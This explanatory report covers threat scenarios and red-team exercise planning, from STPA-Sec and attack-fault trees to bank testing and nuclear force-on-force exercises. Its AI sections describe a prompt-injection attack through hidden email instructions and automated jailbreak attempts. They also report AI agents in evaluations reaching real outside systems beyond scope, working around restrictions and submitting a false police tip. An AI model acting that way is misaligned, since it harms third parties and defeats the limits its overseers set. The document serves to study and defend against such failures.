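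STPA-Sec was better at showing when a problem matters. One insecure transmission function might affect registering a key, locking the car and unlocking it, and STPA-Sec treats these as separate situations. The same researchers did both analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the other. They acknowledge this and propose repeating the comparison with different groups of analysts.

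Yu and colleagues identified 17 insecure function behaviours and 23 general scenarios for software updates in vehicles, and derived constraints from the scenarios. For a scenario in which an attacker bypasses the check on incoming data, for instance, one constraint forbids the bypass and another requires the system to detect a bypass and abort.

*A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* makes the more basic objection that the accident model behind STPA has no motivated adversary. In an earlier version of the researchers' method, safety concerns also crowded out security ones. They now explicitly describe each adversary's intent, access, information and possible actions, and number every link in the control structure that an adversary might reach. The drone's traces leave out these details.

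In their smart-meter example, a customer wants a lower bill, can reach the link between the electricity supply and the meter, and knows that it carries usage readings. The customer changes the readings. One resulting requirement is that the meter send an alert if a month's readings are more than 25% below the local average. This would catch the fraud, but it would also flag an honest household that spends the month abroad, so somebody still has to decide how to respond to an alert.

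### Attack-fault trees

STPA-Sec can leave an analyst with dozens of scenarios and no way to compare them. Attack-fault trees help by breaking one unwanted event into combinations of simpler events, some deliberate and some accidental.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a bank robbery. The robber needs a disabled alarm and an open vault. An *AND gate*, which requires all its inputs, joins these two conditions. The alarm is disabled if the robber hacks it, the robber cuts the power or the power fails by chance. An *OR gate*, which requires only one input, joins these three events. The vault is open if the robber cracks it or somebody forgot to close it. Three ways to disable the alarm and two ways to open the vault make six combinations. In one of them, the power fails by chance and the vault was left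 open, so the robber doesn't have to tamper with either the alarm or the vault.

The smallest combinations that cause the top event are called *minimal cut sets*. Analysts can list them without any numbers, and each one that contains an attack step is the beginning of a threat scenario. If analysts also give each basic event a probability p, they can calculate the probability of the top event:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

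OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The OR formula calculates the probability that none of the events happens and subtracts it from one. Adding the probabilities would overcount cases in which several events happen together.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a drone that might crash into a person. An attacker who wants to flood the drone with messages has to identify the receiving components (probability 0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so the attack succeeds with probability 0.08. The drone goes off course if the attack succeeds or the drone miscalculates its path (0.2), which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.264. It crashes if it goes off course or has a damaged rotor (0.7), which gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.736, or about 0.78. Without the attacker, the probability of a crash would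 be 0.76. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an analyst can use a tree to find that an alarming attack adds little to an already high risk.

Both formulas assume independence, as the calculation for the lift's two safeguards did. The assumption can fail even when no two basic events influence each other. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that these diagrams aren't strictly trees, because one branch can feed several gates. Suppose a power cut with probability 0.01 both disables the bank's alarm and unlocks its vault. Multiplying the two probabilities at the AND gate gives 0.0001, but the right answer is 0.01, because there is only one power cut.

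A deeper problem is that an intelligent attacker may be able to see accidental faults before choosing what to attack. An analyst who treats attack steps like random faults would miss this advantage. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg imagines a system with two components that shuts down if either is disabled. To disable a component, an attacker needs an accidental fault in it, which has probability 0.5, and must also spend 10 units on an attack. An attacker who has to commit in advance can spend 10 units for a success probability of 0.5, or 20 for 0.75. An attacker who can see the faults first attacks only a faulty component, and so reaches 0.75 without ever spending more than 10.

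### An example: the pressure interlock

Consider an invented chemical reactor. On average its pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and an interlock should then shut it down. The interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. An accident requires both events, so the rate is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that somebody attacks the reactor. The attacker disables the interlock with probability 0.2 and, if that works, forces the pressure up with probability 0.9. The attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If somebody makes one attempt a century, the rate is

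0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018 accidents a year,

which is 18 times the accidental rate.

The second multiplication doesn't assume independence, because 0.9 is the probability of forcing the pressure up once the interlock is off. An analyst who added sabotage to the ordinary fault tree as another way for the interlock to fail would get a very different answer, because the tree would combine the disabled interlock with a dangerous pressure that arises by chance once in ten years, even though the attacker intends to cause one the same day.

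The two rates are small enough to add, which gives about 0.0019 accidents a year. Using the combined rate changes which improvement is worth buying. An interlock that is ten times as reliable cuts the total by only about 5%, to 0.00181, while one that is twice as hard to disable cuts it by nearly half, to 0.001. But if the attacker can find out when the interlock is off for maintenance, they don't need to disable it, and their probability of success rises from 0.18 to 0.9. Keeping the maintenance schedule confidential could therefore matter more than either improvement.

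### The problem of attack likelihood

The weakest number in this example is the estimate of one attempt a century. As with the lift, maintenance records can't supply it, and ten years without an attempt are weak evidence of the rate. If attempts came at random at a steady rate of one a century, about 90% of ten-year periods would pass without one. At a rate of one a decade, 37% still would. Real attempts don't come at a steady rate, because they depend on politics, grudges and the attacker's other options.

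This is an old objection. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, describes probability calculations on security fault trees as debatable and reports advice to use the trees to find out how a system fails instead. Following that advice, an analyst could keep the interlock tree and list its combinations without calculating their probabilities. But a plant with a limited budget still has to decide which combination to deal with first.

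An analyst can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss and the feasibility of the attack. Feasibility covers the skill, access, time and money an attacker would need, which specialists can judge without predicting anyone's intentions. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describes earlier work that gives each combination of accidental and attack events a probability for the accidental part and a low, medium or high rating for the attack part, so a reader can tell the two apart. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's own method replaces the probability of an attack step with its cost to the attacker, then finds the highest success probability an attacker can reach at each level of spending. For the interlock, a result might be that an attacker with a given budget can cause the accident with probability 0.18.

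A feasible attack isn't necessarily a likely one. Thousands of people could easily damage a village bus shelter but hardly anybody has a reason to, while a difficult attack on a power station may interest a government. Feasibility ratings also go out of date as attack tools spread. Analysts who rate feasibility tend to end up judging motive anyway. For example, Bakirtzis and colleagues relied on their stakeholders and their analysts' experience when they decided that denial of service was the most likely threat to the drone.

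Another answer is to assume that the attack happens and measure the defence. The plant then sets a limit on the 0.18 instead of arguing about the figure of one attempt a century. Nuclear regulators do something similar with a design basis threat, a defined adversary that a plant must be able to defeat. The approach also fits STPA's concern with the worst case. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* studies one subsystem of a group of drones and sometimes treats every input from outside that subsystem as compromised.

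This answer is better for planning a red-team exercise, because a team can try to disable an interlock but can't measure how often strangers will want to. However, if the plant treats every attack as certain, it has no basis for choosing between a better lock and a better sprinkler system. It also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume, since no defence stops everybody, and that decision reintroduces some judgement about likelihood.

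The plant can still use the attempt rate without claiming to know it. In the example, attacks and accidents contribute equally to the risk when 0.18 times the attempt rate equals 0.0001 a year, which means one attempt in about 1,800 years. Managers who can't say whether to expect an attempt every 50 years or every 500 can still agree that one in 1,800 years is too optimistic. In that case sabotage dominates the risk, provided that the 0.18 is roughly right. If the break-even point had been one attempt in 80 years, they couldn't have told which risk was larger, because 80 years falls within their range of estimates.

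### SAFT-GT: building the trees from a running system

Pekaric and colleagues instead use data about the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Their software, SAFT-GT, also automates much of the work of building the trees, which can be too large to draw by hand. The researchers designed it for systems that reconfigure themselves while running and tested it on a laboratory quadcopter.

A safety expert first writes an ordinary fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause, such as lost messages. SAFT-GT inspects the running drone to find its software components, the data that pass between them and the libraries they depend on. It searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in those components and turns the results into attack trees. An event in the fault tree may be as general as lost messages, while a database entry describes a flaw in one version of one library,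 so the researchers wrote reusable fragments that fill in the steps between them. A program called Storm then calculates the mean time to failure, the average time until the hazard occurs.

For the quadcopter, SAFT-GT searched about 272,400 database entries and found 77 vulnerabilities connected to the hazard. The tree for injuring a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The researchers concede that a text search probably added false matches, which they kept to test the software on unrealistically large trees. The whole run took about 15 minutes, mostly to search the database. Converting and solving each tree took less than four seconds. A drone could therefore repeat the analysis after its configuration changes, but not during an emergency.

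For the attack steps, SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability within a given period. It converts a score s into a rate with

λ = −ln(1 − s) / T,

where T is 30 days. A score of 0.1 gives an average wait of about 285 days. But elsewhere the paper defines the score as the probability of exploitation within 12 months of disclosure, and with that period the average wait would be about nine and a half years. There is a larger problem too. The score concerns exploitation anywhere in the world, and most attackers who use a flaw in a common library will never go near this drone.

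The researchers accept that the resulting times are not predictions, and recommend using them only to compare configurations of the same system or to see whether its risk is rising or falling. This is sensible when only the attack side changes, for example when a new vulnerability appears. It is less reliable when one configuration is more exposed to attacks and another to faults, because attacks and faults must then be measured on the same scale. That is easy to get wrong, as in the published example, where a damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7 in the fault tree but the file for Storm uses 0.7 as a rate. If that rate is per second, like the attack rates, the rotor breaks almost at once and no attack could make a noticeable difference. The paper also says in one place that a falling mean time to failure means a safer system, when it means a less safe one.

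Seven experts discussed SAFT-GT at a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable and six were neutral. All seven were researchers who knew more about safety than security, and they had seen the software presented but hadn't used it. One was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks never enter a public record.

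The main limit on SAFT-GT as a source of threat scenarios is that its automatic search finds only attacks that use published software vulnerabilities. The search can keep up with new vulnerabilities far better than an analyst with a spreadsheet, but it would miss an attack by the dismissed contractor who still has the key to the lift's machine room, because that attack doesn't need a software flaw. Someone would have to think of it and add it to SAFT-GT by hand.

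## How is a threat scenario turned into a red-team exercise?

The dismissed contractor who kept a key to the lift's machine room is a complete threat scenario, but a red team can't act on it yet. It still needs to know how well the contractor understands the controller, whether the team may lie to the caretaker, and what would count as success, since nobody wants the car to actually move with its doors open. An *exercise specification* is a document that settles these points before the exercise begins.

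### The exercise specification

The planner can copy the adversary and the hazard from the scenario. Most of the other fields need new decisions, because the scenario describes a real attack and the exercise has to stop short of one.

| Field | For the lift |
|---|---|
| Adversary profile | One former contractor with a grudge, ordinary tools and no accomplice |
| Starting access and knowledge | A working machine-room key and five years' experience of this controller, but no current passwords |
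| Target hazard | Car moves with its doors open |
| Success criterion | At 7 a.m. the lift is still in service, and the controller sends a run command to the motor while a door contact is open |
| Rules of engagement | The team may enter the machine room and lie about who they are; no force, no cut cables, no passengers, motor isolated |
| Stop conditions | Somebody enters the car, the fire alarm sounds, staff call the police, or the building manager gives the stop word |
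| Evidence to record | The controller's log, a timed account of every step (including failed ones), and who noticed what and when |

The starting access determines which safeguards the exercise tests. If the planner hands the team a key, the exercise gives no evidence about whether people return their keys when they stop working there. The owner can check that more easily in the key register. The planner should also match the team's knowledge to the contractor's. A team of strangers could spend the whole night learning what the contractor already knows, so the planner should give them the wiring diagrams. Giving them the current passwords as well would simulate an adversary who knows more than the contractor does.

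A success criterion should describe an observable state of the system. Getting into the machine room is progress but not success, because the car is still safe at that point. How long a bypass lasts also matters, because one that the caretaker finds within five minutes is a much smaller problem than one that remains until the first passengers arrive.

Isolating the motor makes the exercise safe but prevents the team from producing the hazard. The criterion therefore uses the last observable state before the hazard, a run command with a door contact open. Someone then has to argue that the car would have moved. If the lift has a separate relay that cuts the motor's power whenever the doors are open, that argument fails, and the owner needs to test the relay on its own. Most exercises on dangerous equipment leave a similar gap between the observed state and the hazard, and the specification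 should record it.

In a red-team exercise on an AI product, the team should succeed only if it produces the hazard itself, not just a harmful answer from the model. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions, and the hazard is an approved order for ten times the right dose waiting in the dispensing queue. Getting the model to draft that prescription isn't enough, because a pharmacist may well catch the mistake. The team should have to get an approved order for that dose into the queue of a test copy of the system without triggering an alert. The exercise then tests the pharmacist and the dose checker as well as the model.

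Rules of engagement limit what the team does, while stop conditions cover events the team may not control or even notice. Someone outside the team has to watch for those events and have the authority to end the exercise. The planner should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because a team that keeps trying until something works will produce a very different result from one that gets a single night.

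### Microsoft's planning scheme

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler scheme, called an ontology, that Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe attacks. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The ontology has five main parts. The *System* is the model or application under test, and the *Actor* is the person the team imitates. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe the attack at three levels of detail, from its broad stages to the steps that reproduce it. The *Weakness* is what makes the attack possible, and the *Impact* is what results.

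One of their examples is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to include a malicious link in its summary. The weakness is that language models often have difficulty separating their instructions from the data they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

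Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, the last item in the scheme, and working backwards, much as STPA does from losses. They then consider what the system can do and where people use it. There is no point attacking a small model with encoded instructions if it can't decode them. The same model carries much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write stories.

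The Actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. The team can then use one scheme for both attacks and what Khlaaf would call stress testing, and can tell which of the two each finding came from.

To fully specify an exercise, the scheme would also need fields for rules of engagement and stop conditions. In addition, an Impact need not be a state of the whole system. In one case study, the team placed instructions inside an image to get past a model's safety training, and recorded the impact as "Generation of illegal content". A safety analyst would still need to know who could use that content and what they could do with it. In another, the impact is that a person falls for an automated telephone scam. This is a real loss, but the team's proof of concept shows only that a scammer could build such a system, not how many people it would fool.

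### A written handover from the electricity grid

The analysts who write a threat scenario and the engineers who test it are often different people. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2020) shows how the analysts can hand their work to the engineers. It combines STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that covers both safety and security, with the Holistic Test Description, a set of templates for planning power system tests.

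The case study is a local electricity network in which buildings with solar panels feed power into the grid. In each building, a controller measures the voltage and sets how much *reactive power* the solar inverter injects or absorbs. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it affects the voltage. The loss to prevent is an unstable grid, and the hazard is a voltage that keeps swinging up and down.

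The controller has five settings, from maximum injection to maximum consumption. The analysts found that applying any of the three middle settings too late could make the voltage oscillate. The controller may apply a setting late because the voltage reading reached it late. In the design they consider, readings travel over the building's wireless network, where an attacker could delay them by jamming the signal.

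An invented controller shows why late readings matter. Suppose that every second it removes the whole voltage error it sees, and that the voltage suddenly rises 5 volts too high. If eₜ is the error at second t and the readings are d seconds old, then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − eₜ₋d.

With current readings (d = 0), the error disappears after one second. With readings one second old, the error runs 5, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0, 5 and repeats forever, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed. With readings two seconds old, the swings grow, reaching −10 volts and then +20. A real grid has many controllers with different settings, and substation equipment also adjusts the voltage, so engineers need an experiment, rather than one line of algebra, to find the dangerous delay.

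Smith and colleagues turn each part of the hazard scenario into part of a test:

| Hazard scenario | Test specification |
|---|---|
| Loss: unstable grid, caused by voltage oscillations | Measure the voltage at every load |
| Unsafe control action: a new setting applied too late | Change the local load so that the controller needs a new setting |
| Cause: delayed voltage readings | Delay the readings, for example by 100 milliseconds or one second |
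| Component: wireless link from sensors to controller | Vary which buildings, and how many, receive delayed readings |

The test specification also needs details that the scenario doesn't contain. The test starts with the grid within 10% of 230 volts, the buildings supplying power, and no delay. The engineers keep the power that loads consume and the rule that links voltage to reactive power the same throughout.

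The Holistic Test Description has three levels. A *test case* sets out the question and the conditions for answering it, a *test specification* defines the system and what to vary and measure, and an *experiment specification* describes how to do this in a particular laboratory or simulation. Only the experiment specification includes the attack method. For example, jamming the wireless link and overloading the sensor are different experiments that can implement the same test of delayed readings.

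This separates two questions that red-team exercises often mix up: whether a delay would destabilise the grid, and whether an attacker could cause the delay. Suppose a simulation shows that the voltage starts to swing when readings from ten buildings are more than a second late. A red team could then attack a laboratory copy of the wireless network with no grid attached. It would succeed if it kept readings from ten controllers more than a second late. If the simulation instead showed that only delays of an hour or more were dangerous, the owner might not need a red team.

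The published example isn't ready to run as a red-team exercise. Smith and colleagues don't define how large an oscillation counts as an unstable grid, although their templates have a place for such thresholds, so two engineers could look at the same voltage trace and disagree about whether the loss occurred. The specification also has no adversary profile or stop conditions. The example is good evidence that the handover can work on paper, but the researchers report no results from running the test, so it doesn't show whether the method finds problems that others miss.

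### Choosing the type of exercise

The best type of exercise depends on what the planner doesn't know and on what the test could damage.

If it is unclear who would do what during an attack, a meeting may be enough. In a *tabletop exercise*, the people who would respond to an attack talk through the scenario. The lift's caretaker, manager and maintenance firm might discover within an hour that each assumes another checks for a bypass. The exercise can't damage the lift, but it relies on what people think they would do. A caretaker who promises to check identity cards may still hand over the key at midnight without checking.

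A *wargame* adds an opponent. Each side makes moves and sees some of what the other does, while umpires or a computer model determine the results. Wargames are useful when it is unclear how attackers and defenders would adapt to each other, especially if the system is only a design or is too dangerous to attack. Researchers used one for the AI-run drone swarm. The results depend heavily on the umpires' assumptions. For example, if the umpires wrongly believe that jamming always works, jamming will look like the best attack.

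A *simulation* is usually better for technical questions, such as the effect of a delayed reading. Engineers can run it hundreds of times, changing one value at a time, without cutting off anyone's power. But the results won't reflect anything they left out of the model, which often includes the badly configured equipment and improvised repairs that a real attacker would use.

Only a *live test* shows how the real equipment and staff behave together. Nuclear plants, for example, stage mock armed attacks on their own sites. But a live test can injure people or interrupt a service, and defenders who know the date will be unusually alert.

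In an *automated attack*, a program makes a large number of attempts. This works well against AI models because they may refuse a request many times and then comply when the wording changes slightly. Microsoft's team built an open-source tool for this, PyRIT, because it had too many products for fully manual testing to be practical, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The possible damage depends on what the target can reach. A thousand attempts to make an email assistant leak documents are harmless if the mailbox contains only invented messages, but a single success could be serious if the messages are real.

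Planners can also split a scenario among several types of exercise. This is useful when a full test would be too dangerous, such as forcing up the pressure in a working chemical reactor. In the earlier reactor example, the attacker had a 0.2 probability of disabling the interlock and, after doing so, a 0.9 probability of forcing up the pressure. A red team could test the first figure on a spare controller in a workshop, and engineers could test the second in a simulation. The plant would still need to use a training simulator to test whether operators who noticed the disabled interlock would shut the reactor down by hand.

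### Live tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the banks and other financial firms that regulators select to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least every three years. The test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them, so European banks can't always choose the safer option. Despite its name, the test is a full red-team exercise, because it imitates real adversaries and checks whether the firm's defenders notice them.

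TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and later aligned with DORA, sets out how to run such a test. A threat-intelligence provider studies who might attack this bank and how, then writes scenarios. The red team turns them into an attack plan and has at least twelve weeks to carry it out. A small *control team* inside the bank knows about the test, but the defenders don't. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a *leg-up*, such as a working login, so that one strong safeguard doesn't use up all the time. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

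Testing on live systems makes sense here because much of the uncertainty is about what people will do. A copy of a payment system doesn't include the night-shift staff who decide whether an alert warrants a phone call. A live test could disrupt real payments, so the control team has to manage that risk throughout and can suspend the test.

TIBER-EU also differs from STPA-Sec in where its scenarios come from. Its list of critical functions serves some of the purpose of a list of losses, but the attacks are based on what intelligence analysts know about current adversaries. This keeps the exercise realistic but favours known methods, so such an exercise might have missed the new route into the second Polish heat and power plant. A bank could address this weakness by adding a scenario derived from its own hazard analysis.

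### Why AI exercises tend to stop at the model

Attacks on a bank's computer network usually go through several stages, and so do red-team tests of the network. Published work on AI red-teaming covers far fewer of these stages. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier systematic review to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers report an attack on an AI component, but none reports pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of conventional software. The cyber papers cover the stages better, but none reports an attack on an AI component.

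The missing pre-engagement stage matters most for a safety analysis, because in that stage the team and the system's owner agree on targets, limits and what counts as success. Without it, the team has no specification for the exercise and will probably test whatever is easiest to reach, which for most researchers is a model that answers prompts.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to AI red-teaming being a young field that lacks formal procedures and doesn't imitate adversaries realistically. The two fields also have separate conferences, tools and researchers. Access is probably another reason, since an academic can use a language model for a few dollars but can't easily get permission to attack a hospital that uses it.

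The comparison is based on what papers report, and teams may do more than they publish. A researcher who finds a new way to trick a model has little reason to also describe a routine network scan. Microsoft's team does attack whole products. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, it learned which internal functions an application had, got the application to generate code that ran them, and then extracted private user data. The figures are therefore better evidence of a gap in the research literature than of what large companies do.

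Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Their main argument is that attackers will exploit whichever weakness is easiest to use, whether it is in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the model would miss dangers that arise when individually safe components are combined. It would also miss cases where the right controls make a system secure despite an insecure component.

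They report an opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and needs its own practice. Supporters of this view want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. They also worry that cybersecurity practices would be the wrong structure for a field that is changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues accept much of the factual basis for this view, including that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, that models fail in ways people don't predict, and that some harms, such as damage to a user's mental health, need expertise that cybersecurity teams lack. But they reply that cybersecurity also has problems it can't patch. Engineers deal with Spectre, for example, a class of flaws in modern processors, by making attacks harder and adding other layers of defence.

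Sinha and colleagues have the better argument about planning an exercise, because if the success criterion is a state of the whole system, the team has to be free to attack the whole system. The case for a separate practice is stronger after the exercise, when someone has to decide how to report and repair a weakness that has no patch. It is also stronger for harms with no attacker, such as a chatbot that worsens an honest user's depression, because imitating an adversary wouldn't help a team find them.

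### When the exercise itself causes harm

AI systems can also act as the attacking team. Developers and governments measure AI agents' capabilities by giving them simulated networks to break into. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The same partner had built all four tests and had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

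The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. The legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

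A model can cause this kind of problem without being given an attack task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, and working around restrictions on data and on their own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions and reports minimal real-world impact.

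In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a website. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

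Several of these failures correspond to fields in the exercise specification. The partner's four tests treated a boundary as a fact about the environment, so the models had no rule to follow when that fact turned out to be false. AISI's agents had access without explicit limits, and the web task's instructions set limits but left a gap. Better instructions might not have prevented every case. Anthropic also blames the models in the earlier cyber tests for recklessness and for possibly explaining away evidence that the systems they had reached were real. Sinha and colleagues judged in 2025 that misaligned AI systems seemed to pose very little risk, or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, but the 2026 incidents have made that judgement out of date.

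In August, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and should phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"). Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for another way to finish it. They should also check the isolation before each evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. The false tip came six weeks before these rules, from a task they wouldn't have covered, so it isn't evidence that the rules failed.

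The rules also require a monitor that ends a run as soon as it goes out of scope. Searching logs afterward had proved a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four intrusions but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. The company found the fourth intrusion, from January, only after it identified the missing transcripts in August and scanned them. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

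Cutting off the internet prevents most of this harm, but it also prevents testers from learning some things, such as how an agent behaves on websites not built for the test. Anthropic's August rules therefore allow exceptions. When an outside evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company works with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope.

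## What do mock attacks on nuclear plants show about the full cycle?

At least once every three years, mock attackers try to fight their way to the safety equipment of each operating U.S. nuclear power plant while the plant's guards try to stop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run these *force-on-force* exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). They cover the whole six-step cycle. A safety analysis determines what the attackers target, and the plant must correct the weaknesses they expose. In April 2026 the NRC decided to let plants run the exercises themselves after 2028, which reopened an old dispute about who should write and run such tests.

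### From core damage to a list of targets

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if cooling fails. Spent fuel stored in a pool can also overheat if the water drains away. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a plant's defences must therefore prevent both significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel, either of which could release radioactive material.

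Engineers then work out what would have to fail. A *target set* is a smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause this damage. Take an invented plant where either of two pumps can cool the core, and both pumps can run on power from the grid or from a diesel generator. Then

core damage = (pump A and pump B lost) or (grid and generator lost).

This plant has two target sets, the pair of pumps and the pair of power supplies. In an attack-fault tree, they would be minimal cut sets. Attackers have to destroy everything in one set, so guards succeed if they save one item from each, such as pump A and the generator.

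The list depends on the state of the plant. If mechanics have taken pump B apart, pump A alone is a target set. The regulations therefore require plants to account for changes to the equipment. Plants must also consider cyber attacks, which might disable a pump without anyone entering the building. They must consider equipment outside the guarded areas too. In the example, the power line runs for miles beyond the fence, so the guards have to assume that attackers can cut it and must defend the generator.

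Operator actions can make a target set larger. If an operator can connect a portable pump with its own engine, attackers have to prevent that too. Guards could then defeat either attack by protecting that one operator. But the NRC's definition excludes extraordinary measures, so a plant can't drop a target set from the list by assuming that somebody would improvise.

The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes target sets as the primary basis for a plant's defence plan and warns that the plan might not work if they are incomplete. A force-on-force exercise is a poor way to discover such a gap, because the attackers go after a target set already on the list. If the engineers overlooked a valve that could drain the fuel pool, the guards might win every exercise and still leave the valve undefended.

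NRC inspectors have checked the lists of target sets separately. They completed 22 of these reviews in 2025 and reported no problems, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. That is reassuring only if the inspectors would have noticed a missing target set. Since July 2026, inspectors have sampled target sets as one of several subjects in a broader annual inspection.

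### The adversary a plant must defeat

*Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, publicly describes the *design basis threat*, the adversary specified for every plant. It includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment matters and have inside help. It also includes vehicle bombs, an internal threat and a cyber attack. The NRC assumes a specific number of attackers, but the public rule doesn't give it.

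Because the adversary is fixed, the NRC doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, and the plant and the inspectors have a common standard when they disagree about whether a scenario is too hard.

Someone still has to decide which attacks the exercises leave out. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after the 2001 attacks but never required defences against jets or drones. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security rules. If Lyman is right, a plant could pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to a drone attack.

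### Planning week and exercise week

In the 2025 exercises, NRC inspectors spent two separate weeks at each site. During the first, called planning week, they toured the plant, studied its written defence plan and ran tabletop drills on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios that targeted possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turned each scenario into a detailed plan for the inspectors to approve.

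The plant then had two weeks to prepare the referees' instructions and challenge anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. Starting in 2027, the NRC will give plants three weeks. Challenges can remove unfair scenarios, but the process also reveals the plan to some of the plant's staff before the attack.

During exercise week, the mock attackers tried to reach the target set and simulate its destruction. Both sides used blank-firing weapons with laser equipment to simulate shots. The plant's normal guard force stayed on duty and took no part, so a real attacker couldn't take advantage of the exercise.

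These arrangements provide most of an exercise specification. The design basis threat defines the adversary profile, and the target set defines the success criterion. As with the lift's isolated motor, the exercise stops before the hazard occurs, so the safety analysis has to show how destroyed pumps would lead to melted fuel.

### What the results mean

The NRC used four categories for the results in 2025. They are easiest to understand in terms of the target set:

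| Result | What happened to the target set |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected it |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of it, but not all |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or disabled all of it |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a serious refereeing failure, made the result impossible to judge |

If the attackers in the invented example destroyed pump A but not pump B, the exercise would be marginal. The report to Congress instead defines effective and ineffective exercises by whether the plant showed that it could carry out its approved defence plan. The target-set definition in the NRC staff's background paper is more useful for safety, because guards could follow a bad plan perfectly and still fail to protect the reactor.

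An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards win, if they stop the attackers with tactics that contradict their training or that the plant's plan didn't anticipate. The equipment survives, but the exercise provides little evidence about the plan the plant normally relies on.

The NRC conducted 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility, with two exercises scheduled for each. Two exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a third because of a lapse in government funding. Of the 33 that took place, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In 2024, 34 of 38 exercises were effective and the other four were indeterminate, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

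From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. Lyman puts the failure rate at about five to ten percent of plants each year. That is slightly high for the whole period, since 2020 and 2024 had no ineffective exercises. If the NRC made about 18 inspections a year, the eight failures would be between five and six percent of inspections.

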